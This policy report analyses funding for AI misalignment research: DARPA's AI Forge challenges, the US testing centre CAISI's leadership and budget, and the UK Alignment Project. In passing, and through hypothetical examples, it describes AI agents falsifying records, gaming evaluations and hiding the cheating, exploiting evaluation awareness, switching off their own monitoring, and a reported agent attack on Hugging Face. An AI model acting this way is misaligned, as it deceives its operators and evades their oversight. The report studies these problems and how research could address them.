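| Interpretability | Why did an AI agent take a particular series of actions? | Related methods |
| Interpretability | How can people check AI-generated science that goes beyond their own expertise? | Related methods |
| AI control | Will a model keep to its operator's intent, and ask for help when it is unsure? | Direct misalignment research |
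| AI control | Where did each part of an AI system come from, and what has changed? | General trustworthy-AI research |
| AI control | Can engineers contain an agent they do not trust? | Direct misalignment research |
| AI control | Can operators correct an agent while it is working? | Related methods |
| AI control | Do an agent's test results predict what it will do in real use? | Direct misalignment research (borderline) |
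| Adversarial robustness | How can a model withstand corrupted training data? | General trustworthy-AI research |
| Adversarial robustness | How can a system withstand attackers who learn from each attempt? | General trustworthy-AI research |
| Adversarial robustness | How can a group of agents keep working if an attacker controls some of them? | General trustworthy-AI research |
| Adversarial robustness | How can a system go on learning without an attacker corrupting it? | General trustworthy-AI research |
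| Adversarial robustness | How should testers measure robustness? | General trustworthy-AI research |

On this count, three challenges are direct misalignment research, six are related methods and six are general trustworthy-AI research.

Most interpretability methods find correlations. For example, a researcher may notice that a pattern of internal activity appears whenever the army's fuel scheduler marks a late delivery as complete. DARPA wants to know what causes such behaviour and what effect that cause will have in new conditions. The researcher could suppress the pattern and see whether the false entries stop. The National Deep Inference Fabric allows this kind of experiment. To show that she can also predict behaviour, she would have to forecast from the model's internals that it will falsify more records before an inspection, and then check. A good team could probably do this for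 one behaviour in one model within a year. DARPA's larger goal, a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", would take much longer.

Researchers can also look for causes without seeing inside a model. Suppose an agent ordering spare parts overfills a warehouse at step 300 of a simulated task, and its log shows that at step 40 it misread a label, taking a quantity in dozens for single items. The researchers restart the simulation from step 40 and run it 20 times with the original label and 20 times with a clearer one. If the warehouse overflows 18 times with the original label and twice with the clearer one, they have good evidence that the misreading caused the overflow. The method works on commercial models whose internals are secret, but researchers must be able to restart the situation, which they can't do with a real warehouse.

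Expert analysis of this kind is slow, so DARPA also wants software that explains models automatically. DARPA warns that such software could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", meaning explanations that sound right but do not describe what the model did. A team could test its software by planting 100 known faults in a set of models and counting how many the software identifies. As with TrojAI, software that does well on this test might still miss faults a model learned by accident.

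Of the five challenges, the one on AI agents is the most closely related to misalignment. DARPA wants operators to be able to trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. Alignment researchers would want the same information, but DARPA's stated reason is to let operators audit the agent's work, so this report classifies the challenge under related methods.

The last interpretability challenge is about AI systems that do science. It includes scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. DARPA suggests using other AI systems as judges, and asks researchers to test whether the judges are reliable. This test is sensible because a judge trained on the same material as the system it is judging might make the same mistakes.

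### How the June report treats misalignment

DARPA deals with misalignment mainly in the control challenges. Broadly, it wants AI systems that do what their operators intend, that people can correct or stop, and whose tests reliably predict their later behaviour.

In its challenge on containing agents, DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, partly because of "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". This is nearly the same as this report's definition of misalignment. DARPA uses "AI control" in the broad sense, but its containment research would also fit the narrow sense, because the safeguards have to work even if the agent is misaligned.

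The steerability challenge is hard to classify. DARPA attributes some failures to developers who set the wrong objective and others to "goal misgeneralization", which it describes as an ability that works in training and then fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers normally use the term for a system that keeps its ability in the new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

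For example, a robot might learn to refuel trucks at depots where the pump is always beside the north gate. At a new depot with the pump to the south, it drives skilfully to the north gate and waits there, because it learned to reach the gate. A robot that crashed in the new depot would fit DARPA's description, but researchers would learn nothing about its goals from the crash. A team could therefore respond to this challenge with ordinary reliability research. The challenge is classed as direct because DARPA presents it as a way to prevent "failures of intent", but some projects under it might not count as direct.

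DARPA's main purpose in the challenge on testing agents is to predict performance. It recognizes that a capable agent can learn that it is being tested and exploit the test, and it names "evaluation awareness" as a problem to solve. It also wants testers to "probe for deception and goal drift" and to estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. AI Forge therefore addresses weaknesses that could make the guarantees from AI Quantified, an earlier DARPA programme, fail for a deceptive system.

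The adversarial robustness challenges deal with attackers, though a few of the methods could have other uses. DARPA says checking all the data in an internet-sized training set is probably impossible, so it wants ways to limit the harm from corrupted data and to detect hidden backdoors. A project focused on detecting backdoors would resemble TrojAI and might count as related methods.

DARPA's position is that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks. It asks researchers to stop attackers from exploiting the learning process. But a system could also learn a bad goal from data that nobody has tampered with. If officers reward the fuel scheduler for a good delivery record, it could learn to falsify entries months after passing its safety tests. DARPA does not ask for research on that problem here, even though a tool for spotting harmful changes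 in behaviour might help with both problems.

### What changed in the second list

The second list is shorter and partly reorganized. The table compares its titles with the June challenges. The matches are inferences from the wording.

| Second list | Likely origin in the June list |
|---|---|
| Predict emerging failure | Partly new, with more emphasis on early warning |
| Establish causal accountability | Merges causal interpretability and the study of failures over many steps |
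| Enforce authorized bounds | Probably merges containment and correction of working agents |
| Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Kept |
| Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | New as a separate challenge |
| Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Kept |
| Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Probably merges several robustness challenges and adds recovery |
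| Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise | Kept, but moved from interpretability to assurance |
| Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Probably extends the challenge on testing agents |

Four topics no longer have challenges named after them: automated explanations, agent interpretability, records of where components came from, and robustness measurement. Other challenges may still cover some of them. Of the four, losing a separate challenge on agents would matter most to alignment researchers, because agents have more opportunity to act on a hidden goal than systems that only answer questions.

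The most relevant addition is the challenge on autonomous research and development. In June, DARPA mentioned an AI scientist showing "rogue behavior" only as one case where its containment research could be used. In the second list, controlling such systems is a separate challenge, under the general question of whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as AI becomes more capable. Because that question is about loss of control, all three control challenges could count as direct misalignment research. The direct share would then rise from three of 15 to three of nine, but much of the rise comes from merging challenges in the other subjects, so it does not show that more money will go to misalignment.

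### How a university applies

Under the first cycle's rules, a university could join the AI Forge forum without an existing federal contract. A professor at a member university who wanted to study whether AI agents behave differently when they recognize a test would answer Riverside Research's call for proposals with a five-page abstract on one of the listed challenges. She would also submit a cost estimate, the CVs of key staff, details of any existing intellectual property the project would use, and a letter of support from the university's administration.

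Her university can submit only one abstract per cycle. If it sends two, reviewers will consider only the first that meets the rules. The professor may have to beat colleagues in computer security or robotics before anyone in government reads her idea. She could also join a team led by another university, since that does not count against her university's limit.

Riverside sends the abstracts to the AI Forge Governing Council, which chooses which teams will present on Pitch Day. The professor or a co-leader must present, preferably in person, and the university generally pays for the trip. The council then picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university. For the next 12 months, the professor must spend at least 20% of her time on the project. Her team then demonstrates its results to the council.

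GovSignals does not name the council's members. It lists 13 government sponsors, and all except NSF and CAISI are defence or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command. If the council has a similar make-up, a proposal will need to persuade people who mainly want to use AI in military or intelligence work.

### Citizenship, licensing and ineligible institutions

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can take part, and someone on an H-1B work visa can be a technical lead. In June, DARPA had expected to apply the citizenship rule to all key research staff.

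Applying still takes a lot of paperwork. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs a written justification, a government form and two identity documents. The government must approve each foreign participant before they can take part in the pitch phase. Many doctoral students in AI are foreign nationals, so a group with several of them has more work to do to apply and may not know in time who can join.

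Results should be available under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone, including companies and alignment researchers outside the programme, use the software for free, change it or sell it. The programme encourages teams to use the Apache 2.0 licence, and they need government approval to use an equivalent one. In June, DARPA told universities not to respond unless they would share their intellectual property with the rest of the forum. All the work must also qualify as fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish.

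Lead applicants must be US universities or military academies. Private companies and consultants can join a university's team if Riverside approves, so an independent alignment organization might take part as a subcontractor but could not lead. The rules entirely exclude federal agencies that are not academic institutions, federally funded research centres such as the national laboratories, and the research centres that some universities run for the Defense Department.

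Excluding those university centres is odd, because in June DARPA had asked universities to describe any agreements with them that could provide engineering help. The exclusion probably directs more of the money to professors and students, but it also keeps out engineers who have security clearances and experience with military systems, as well as the Energy Department's experts on AI and nuclear weapons.

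### Why the advertised awards shrank, and the $40 million total

In its June request, DARPA said Project Ventures would range from $750,000 to "$3M or higher". The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. The website Granted AI still listed the $750,000 to $3 million range after the deadline, so a university relying on it could have planned a project at twice the cap.

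Neither DARPA nor GovSignals explains the difference, but the June document was a planning notice and did not promise any awards. The cap also applied only to the first cycle, and DARPA may allow larger projects later. Computing costs could explain part of the gap, though it is unclear whether DARPA's original range included them. Applicants had to estimate how much computing time or access to commercial models they needed, but leave hardware and cloud services out of their main cost total. A project with $1.5 million for staff and overhead and $1 million for computing would total $2.5 million, within the original range.

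The $1.5 million cap is still high for a university project. Scott Niekum's NSF grant at UMass Amherst provides about $200,000 a year, so the largest Project Venture could spend more than seven times as much in its single year. If a university charges 50 cents of overhead for each dollar of direct research spending, $1 million of the $1.5 million would be left for the research.

The only published total for the programme is $40 million. It comes from a Defense Department press release, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* dates to 8 October. In the release, the department announced an agreement with NSF to look for ways to work together, and listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first subjects of joint interest. In the full text, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden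 Age*, the department does not break down the sum or state how many years it covers, how much each agency will pay, or whether it includes computing.

DARPA's and NSF's programme pages give no budget, and neither does NSF's announcement of the programme. The $40 million is therefore best treated as a planned total, not as evidence that money has been appropriated specifically for AI Forge or that either agency has committed money to a university.

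The $40 million would fund at most 26 projects at the $1.5 million cap, or about four per cycle with two cycles a year for three years. This fits DARPA's expectation of several awards a year, but if all 129 institutions applied in every cycle, only about one in 30 would win. The real number of projects at that price would be lower, because Riverside and GovSignals presumably also have to be paid. The same press release announces $200 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, five times the figure for AI Forge.

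### Would the projects help alignment researchers?

DARPA's best argument for AI Forge is that neither universities nor companies can easily do this research alone. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, says in DARPA's announcement that companies have the largest models and computers, while universities do deeper basic research and train future researchers. For alignment researchers, access to the newest models would be an advantage over an ordinary NSF grant.

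The value of that access depends on what researchers can see. DARPA promises access to "frontier-scale compute and models", but the first cycle's rules mention only cloud services and model credits. With ordinary customer access, researchers could study why an agent failed after 300 steps, but they could not find the internal cause of a decision in a company's best model, which is the subject of DARPA's leading interpretability challenge. For that, they would need either a special agreement with the company or a downloadable model, and they can already study downloadable models on the Fabric.

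It is also unclear which companies have joined. Eight attended the workshop, but in late August the programme's website listed only government bodies and universities as participants. DARPA offers companies more credibility in national security and a chance to influence how the next generation of AI systems is verified. These incentives also give companies an interest in which tests the researchers develop. Open licensing reduces this problem, since outsiders can examine and improve the tests.

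A one-year limit has some advantages because several generations of AI systems can appear during a five-year grant. A team with an experienced postdoctoral researcher and working software could build a useful test of evaluation awareness in 12 months, but a professor who first had to hire someone might lose a third of that time.

The programme is poorly suited to slower research. Collecting the data to find out whether an agent's goals change over months of use could take most of the year. A professor supporting a doctoral student for five years would need other funding for the remaining four. Universities can apply again in later cycles, but their proposals must fit a new list of challenges, and the rules do not guarantee renewals for successful projects.

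DARPA described misalignment and deception plainly, at a time when other agencies were avoiding the word "safety", because it needs military agents that are dependable and don't hide their mistakes from commanders. But it also expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Some researchers will not want to help put AI agents into military use, even if their own project is about making those agents safer.

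NSF's involvement does little to make AI Forge more civilian. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, represents the agency publicly on the programme. NSF's earlier AI safety programme was in its computing directorate. Gianchandani welcomed AI Forge for linking universities and AI companies with uses identified by the intelligence agencies. The Cipher Brief reports that he also spoke at a meeting on NSF's national security mission shortly before the administration published its fiscal 2027 budget request. NSF faces a 54% cut, which gives it a strong reason to stress its value to national security.

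The limit of one abstract per university may do more than any of this to keep misalignment research out of the programme. George Washington University (where Shi Feng studies deceptive models), UMass Amherst, George Mason and Northeastern are all members of the forum and have researchers with relevant experience. But each university will want to submit the abstract most likely to win, and because the sponsors are mostly defence and intelligence bodies, that could easily be a proposal on cyberattacks.

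## The federal AI testing centre in 2026

CAISI advises on AI Forge, but its main job is testing AI companies' models. In 2026 it lost two directors, published fewer of its results and got a new name. The administration wanted to more than double its budget, and some members of Congress wanted to give it ten times as much. As of early November, Congress had provided none of the extra money.

### Two directors gone by July

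In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lost the position within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Transformer's account is more convincing, because the department gave no reason for changing its mind and the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

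His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July. It gave no reason, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* reports that an official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026). The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors (Khanna, 2026). The other reports support that description only for Burns.

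Arvind Raman, NIST's director since May, also became the centre's acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

The same report mentions other departures but gives no number, and NIST does not publish a staff count for the centre. The nearest official figure, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, is 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026, only some of which are at CAISI. Paul Christiano was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, so it had kept at least one senior expert on alignment.

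### Which reports stopped

On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director was to decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models.

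Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a role for the NSA but wanted it to work with CAISI, and he asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible.

The ban was narrower in practice than some accounts suggest. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained only that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject it was supposed to study under the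 Action Plan.

There is little sign of model assessments after July. NIST's list of AI news includes none, but the list is incomplete: it also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. It is hard to tell how many reports on American models the public lost, because most of CAISI's recent published assessments were already about Chinese ones. In July, Transformer looked at the companies' own documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and found several weaknesses credited to the British institute but none to CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems privately.

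The loss of results on American models is more serious for research on misalignment. If CAISI's testers found that an American company's agent sometimes switched off its own monitoring, the company could fix the fault without anyone else hearing about it. University researchers could not check the finding or look for the same behaviour in other models.

### The second renaming

The centre probably became CAISSI within days of Trump's 29 September order on the term "super intelligence". The date on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) shows that NIST changed its main AI page on 30 September, and guidance the centre published in October carried the new name.

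The first renaming, in June 2025, came with a narrower mission, but this one seems to have changed only the vocabulary. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match the ones Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still do not mention misalignment or loss of control.

### Why the budget figures differ

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computing. Including half of the loan, Transformer estimates the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million.

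NIST's budget documents start from $11 million instead of $10 million, and NIST does not explain the difference. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, divides the increase requested for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027 into $0.947 million for rising costs and $16.053 million to expand CAISI. Adding both amounts to $10 million gives $27 million, NIST's total for the centre. The extra million might therefore be an allowance for inflation.

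However, the $0.947 million covers all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI's proportional share would be only about $170,000. A better explanation may be that NIST assigned $56 million to AI in fiscal 2026, $1 million more than the minimum Congress had set, and gave the extra million to CAISI. That would also fit the June briefing in which Gates and Szakal describe an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The $17 million they add includes the inflation allowance, so they would be counting it twice if the $11 million already contained it.

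The $27 million and $28 million figures differ because NIST's submission adds only the $16 million meant for CAISI, while Gates and Szakal add the whole increase for NIST's AI work. The $27 million figure is the better measure of what the administration wanted to give the centre.

### The fiscal 2027 request

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request, fiscal 2027 | House committee, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
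| NIST laboratories, without earmarks | $857.2 million | $843.9 million | $729.2 million | $725.4 million |
| NIST's AI work | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | Unclear |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $27 million | Unclear |

The administration asked to increase AI funding by 30% and to cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole by 14%. AI was the only research area for which it proposed an increase. Quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their budgets, and the largest cut in dollars, $52.9 million, would be to the basic science of measurement. Excluding AI, the laboratories would lose almost 17% of their funding.

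NIST planned to spend $11 million of CAISI's increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million was for research and publishing evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST's performance target was to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. The administration sent Congress this target in April and told the centre to stop publishing two months later.

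The request would pay for 34 new positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. No job title includes alignment, interpretability or control, though a research scientist could work on any of them. Under NIST's breakdown, $829,000 of the $16 million would go to grants and $3.0 million to research contracts, so a university team studying deception would have little to apply for.

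Hiring may be as much of a problem as money. The technical posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000, and Kratsios told Congress in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more at a company. NIST also had trouble spending its existing AI funds. In fiscal 2025 it committed $38.2 million of the $51.0 million for AI, leaving $12.8 million, more than CAISI's maximum for a whole year. NIST could carry that money forward, and 2025 was an unusual year because of the late budget and the staff losses. Still, if CAISI quickly received $27 million, it might not be able to spend it well in the first year.

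### The House, the Senate and the December deadline

The House committee rejected the administration's plan to end NIST's $175 million programme for small manufacturers, but it cut funding for NIST's laboratories. It approved $725 million for the laboratories, $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 and $4 million less than the administration requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* summary. The summary gives no figure for CAISI. If the committee accepted the full $73 million for AI, the extra $4 million cut would have to come from other laboratory work.

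The Senate committee had not approved its version by mid-June, and it is unclear whether it did later. As of early November, the next funding deadline was 11 December. It is unclear whether Congress then passed a full-year bill or another temporary one.

At the fiscal 2026 rate, CAISI would get at most about $2 million for the first 72 days of the fiscal year, with nothing for the 34 new positions.

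### The bill to put the centre into law

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law for the first time and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

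The bill would authorize $20 million for the centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If the bill became law, appropriators could still write "up to $10 million" into the next spending agreement, leaving the centre's budget unchanged. They could also provide more than $10 million without the bill, since CAISI has always relied on money from NIST's research account. The $20 million is less than the $27 million the administration had requested two months earlier.

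Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". At the committee's meeting he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to risk the bill's progress.

Transformer gives a different reason for the withdrawal, citing two people familiar with the talks. They said a House rule limits how much new funding a bill can authorize, and that this bill's $20 million limit stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call's account of the meeting is more reliable, but the rule would explain why Babin thought a larger sum could endanger the bill.

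Obernolte also offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. That limit could matter as much as the funding, because a testing office spends much of its budget on staff.

### How the OpenAI attack entered the argument

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Kratsios appeared before the House Science Committee the next day. Obernolte called the attack a "loss of control at OpenAI" and said it showed how urgent CAISI's work was, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He repeated that the centre would need nearly $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not name a sum.

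Until then, the case for funding CAISI had mostly been about competitiveness, standards and security. Obernolte's argument was about an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. But the budget request would pay mainly for tests of what models can do, such as breaking into a network. Those tests could show that an agent is capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not whether it would attack without instructions. Testing that requires giving the agent an ordinary task and an opportunity to go beyond it. More money for the centre would help only if its managers chose to run such tests.

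### What the staff research

Much of the centre's published research is about measurement. A March report on monitoring AI systems after release draws on three workshops and a literature review (NIST, 2026). It lists gaps, including the need for better field studies and incident records. Another report covers the statistics of testing language models. Both reports are general research on trustworthy AI.

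The centre's work on agents that cheat in evaluations is closer to the study of misalignment. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into 100 practice servers, and it succeeds on 60. They then find from its logs that it got the solution from a website in 15 of those cases. Its score for hacking skill should be 45.

The testers would have to find out why the agent cheated to learn whether it was misaligned. They could run the test again after telling it not to look up solutions. If it stopped, it had probably just misunderstood the rules, but if it continued and left the website out of its final report, it would be knowingly breaking a rule and hiding it. The centre presents cheating as a problem for test accuracy, so the work counts as related methods research, but the same logs could be useful for studying deception.

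In October, after the attack on Hugging Face, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published guidance that deals with loss of control more directly. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI. They cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine the operator's rules or human oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

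NIST's AI consortium also gained a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. Its members commented on the guidance. In November, NIST published plans for further work on harm from agents' unintended actions and on cyberattacks against AI systems (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

The October guidance's stated aim places it with direct misalignment work, but it advises on how to handle an incident and does not investigate why agents act this way. NIST gives no budget for the guidance or for the work on cheating.

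### Closer to the White House

In early November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials and did not identify the office. In response to questions, the White House pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to him and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is unclear whether the centre's officials were to report to the force.

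Some people hope the arrangement will give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Officials who spoke to the White House regularly would be harder to overlook. The centre had lacked influence. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The centre had apparently tested them days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for reporting software vulnerabilities found with AI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

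The hope of more money is less convincing. The White House did not need persuading, since the administration had already requested $27 million in April and Kratsios had supported more resources in July. Congress had yet to provide the money. A strong push from the White House might help persuade Congress, but there was no sign of one by November.

Critics fear that officials could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The removal of Burns and the order to stop publishing support that fear. Both happened while the centre reported only through NIST and the Commerce Department, so the formal structure had not protected it. An informal line to the White House would make interference easier and make it harder for outsiders to learn who had asked for a change. The House bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but its main provisions would not stop the White House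 from choosing its director or holding back its reports.

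## Comparison with the UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives grants for alignment research, unlike its US counterpart, CAISI. AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, a week after the White House published the AI Action Plan. By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects to share about £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* values the company's $7.5 million contribution at about £5.6 million, a rate of $1.34 to the pound. At that early-2026 rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million.

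### How the fund grew

The fund started with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers had six weeks to apply. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in 13 won a grant. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and assigned each team one of its own experts as a research sponsor, who helped improve the plan and budget but did not sit on the final panel.

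AISI had hoped to tell applicants the result by 19 November 2025. The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, along with new backers including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The new backers helped add £12 million to the fund.

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is £450,000 (about $600,000), based on £27 million for 60 projects. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but only 4 to 6 months for those it paid for directly (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Four months is very short for university research. A professor who had to recruit someone first could ask for a later start, and AISI said it would not reject a good proposal for that reason alone.

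In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By mid-August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was saying on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason there, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The £27 million is therefore a single round of funding, not an annual budget.

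### Whose money it is

Several governments, companies and charities pay for the Alignment Project, and most of them have not said how much they gave.

| Type of funder | Funder | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Unclear |
| Other governments | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organization CIFAR | Up to $1 million, presumably Canadian |
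| Other governments | Australian AI Safety Institute | Unclear |
| Companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Companies | Anthropic | Computing, amount unclear |
| Companies | Microsoft | Unclear |
| Charities and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Unclear |

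The British government's share of the £27 million is at most about £21.4 million ($29 million), the amount left after subtracting OpenAI's grant, and is actually lower because other funders also contributed. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits, the maximum falls to £16.4 million. The credits are probably separate, though, since CIFAR described them as an addition to the original £15 million.

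Canada's contribution funds only Canadian research. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that two of its researchers received their grants through CIFAR. At least part of this "global" fund is therefore national money that the funders have agreed to spend together.

OpenAI says its money did not influence how the AI Security Institute (AISI) chose projects and only paid for more of the projects reviewers had already approved. That is plausible, because the company joined after the application process had begun. However, AISI's guidance for applicants, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so private backers could have more influence in a later round.

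The Alignment Project's list of funders includes no US government body. The CAISI on the list is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, not the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials.

### The research agenda

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", according to its *Our priority research areas*. It asks researchers to work either on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, which is AI control in the narrow sense, or on designing systems that do not try.

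The AI Security Institute organized its agenda by academic discipline to attract people who have never worked on alignment. A mathematician can go straight to the questions about complexity theory, and an economist to those about game theory. *Learning Theory*, one part of the agenda, covers how training shapes what a model does in new situations.

The whole fund counts as direct misalignment research if judged by its stated aim. Some of the 60 projects would probably look more like general computer science or economics if the researchers had applied to a different funder.

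### Three funded projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts, opinions and lies. LawZero plans to record where each piece of text came from and how much to trust it. A model might then learn that a forum user claims a pump is safe, rather than that the pump is safe. In a second part of the project, one component proposes a hypothesis and another checks it. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the discussion. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own.

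The design could make deception easier to spot, but the written discussion is useful only if it reflects what the components compute. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the review, but it is unclear how it dealt with this one.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies the economics of incentives to AI. Economists use mechanism design to choose rules under which self-interested people reach a good result, as in a well-run auction. Bergemann and Morris will model how an AI system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its users. They will also study "memory design", since developers can decide what an AI system remembers.

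For example, an army inspector could ask a fuel-scheduling system why a delivery was late, erase its memory of the exchange, and ask again, which is impossible with a human officer. If the system had invented its first answer, it might invent a different one the second time. The method could fail if the model had learned a particular lie in training, because it could repeat that lie without remembering the first conversation.

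The third project, at Stanford, is about training. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a program that adjusts the model's parameters until the model makes few errors. Very different sets of parameters can do equally well in training, and developers cannot easily predict which set the optimiser will find. For example, the robot that refuels trucks might have learned to find the pump instead of the north gate.

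Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. An ordinary optimiser is roughly like a ball that rolls downhill, losing speed until it settles in a dip. Their method conserves the ball's energy so that it keeps moving, and they can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. If that works for large models, developers might find out before training which behaviour a model is more likely to learn, and change the training to favour a different one. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to use this to steer models towards "more complex, aligned solutions".

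They first have to show that the method works at a useful scale. Even then, no one will be able to identify the aligned solutions from the probabilities alone. Someone would still have to distinguish a robot that looks for pumps from one that looks for gates.

### American recipients

At least four of the 60 projects have American recipients. Two are the Yale–MIT project and the one on optimisers, and Stanford's department of management science and engineering reports two more. In one, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. In the other, John Duchi leads a team studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, a question close to the one NSF is paying Scott Niekum to study.

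At the average grant size, these four projects would have received about $2.4 million in total. The four relevant NSF grants found since July 2025 add up to about the same amount, although both counts are incomplete and the NSF money covers several more years. A British-led fund may therefore be supporting as much explicit alignment work at American universities as NSF's ordinary grant programmes are. It is unclear which funder pays for each project, so some of the money could come from American companies.

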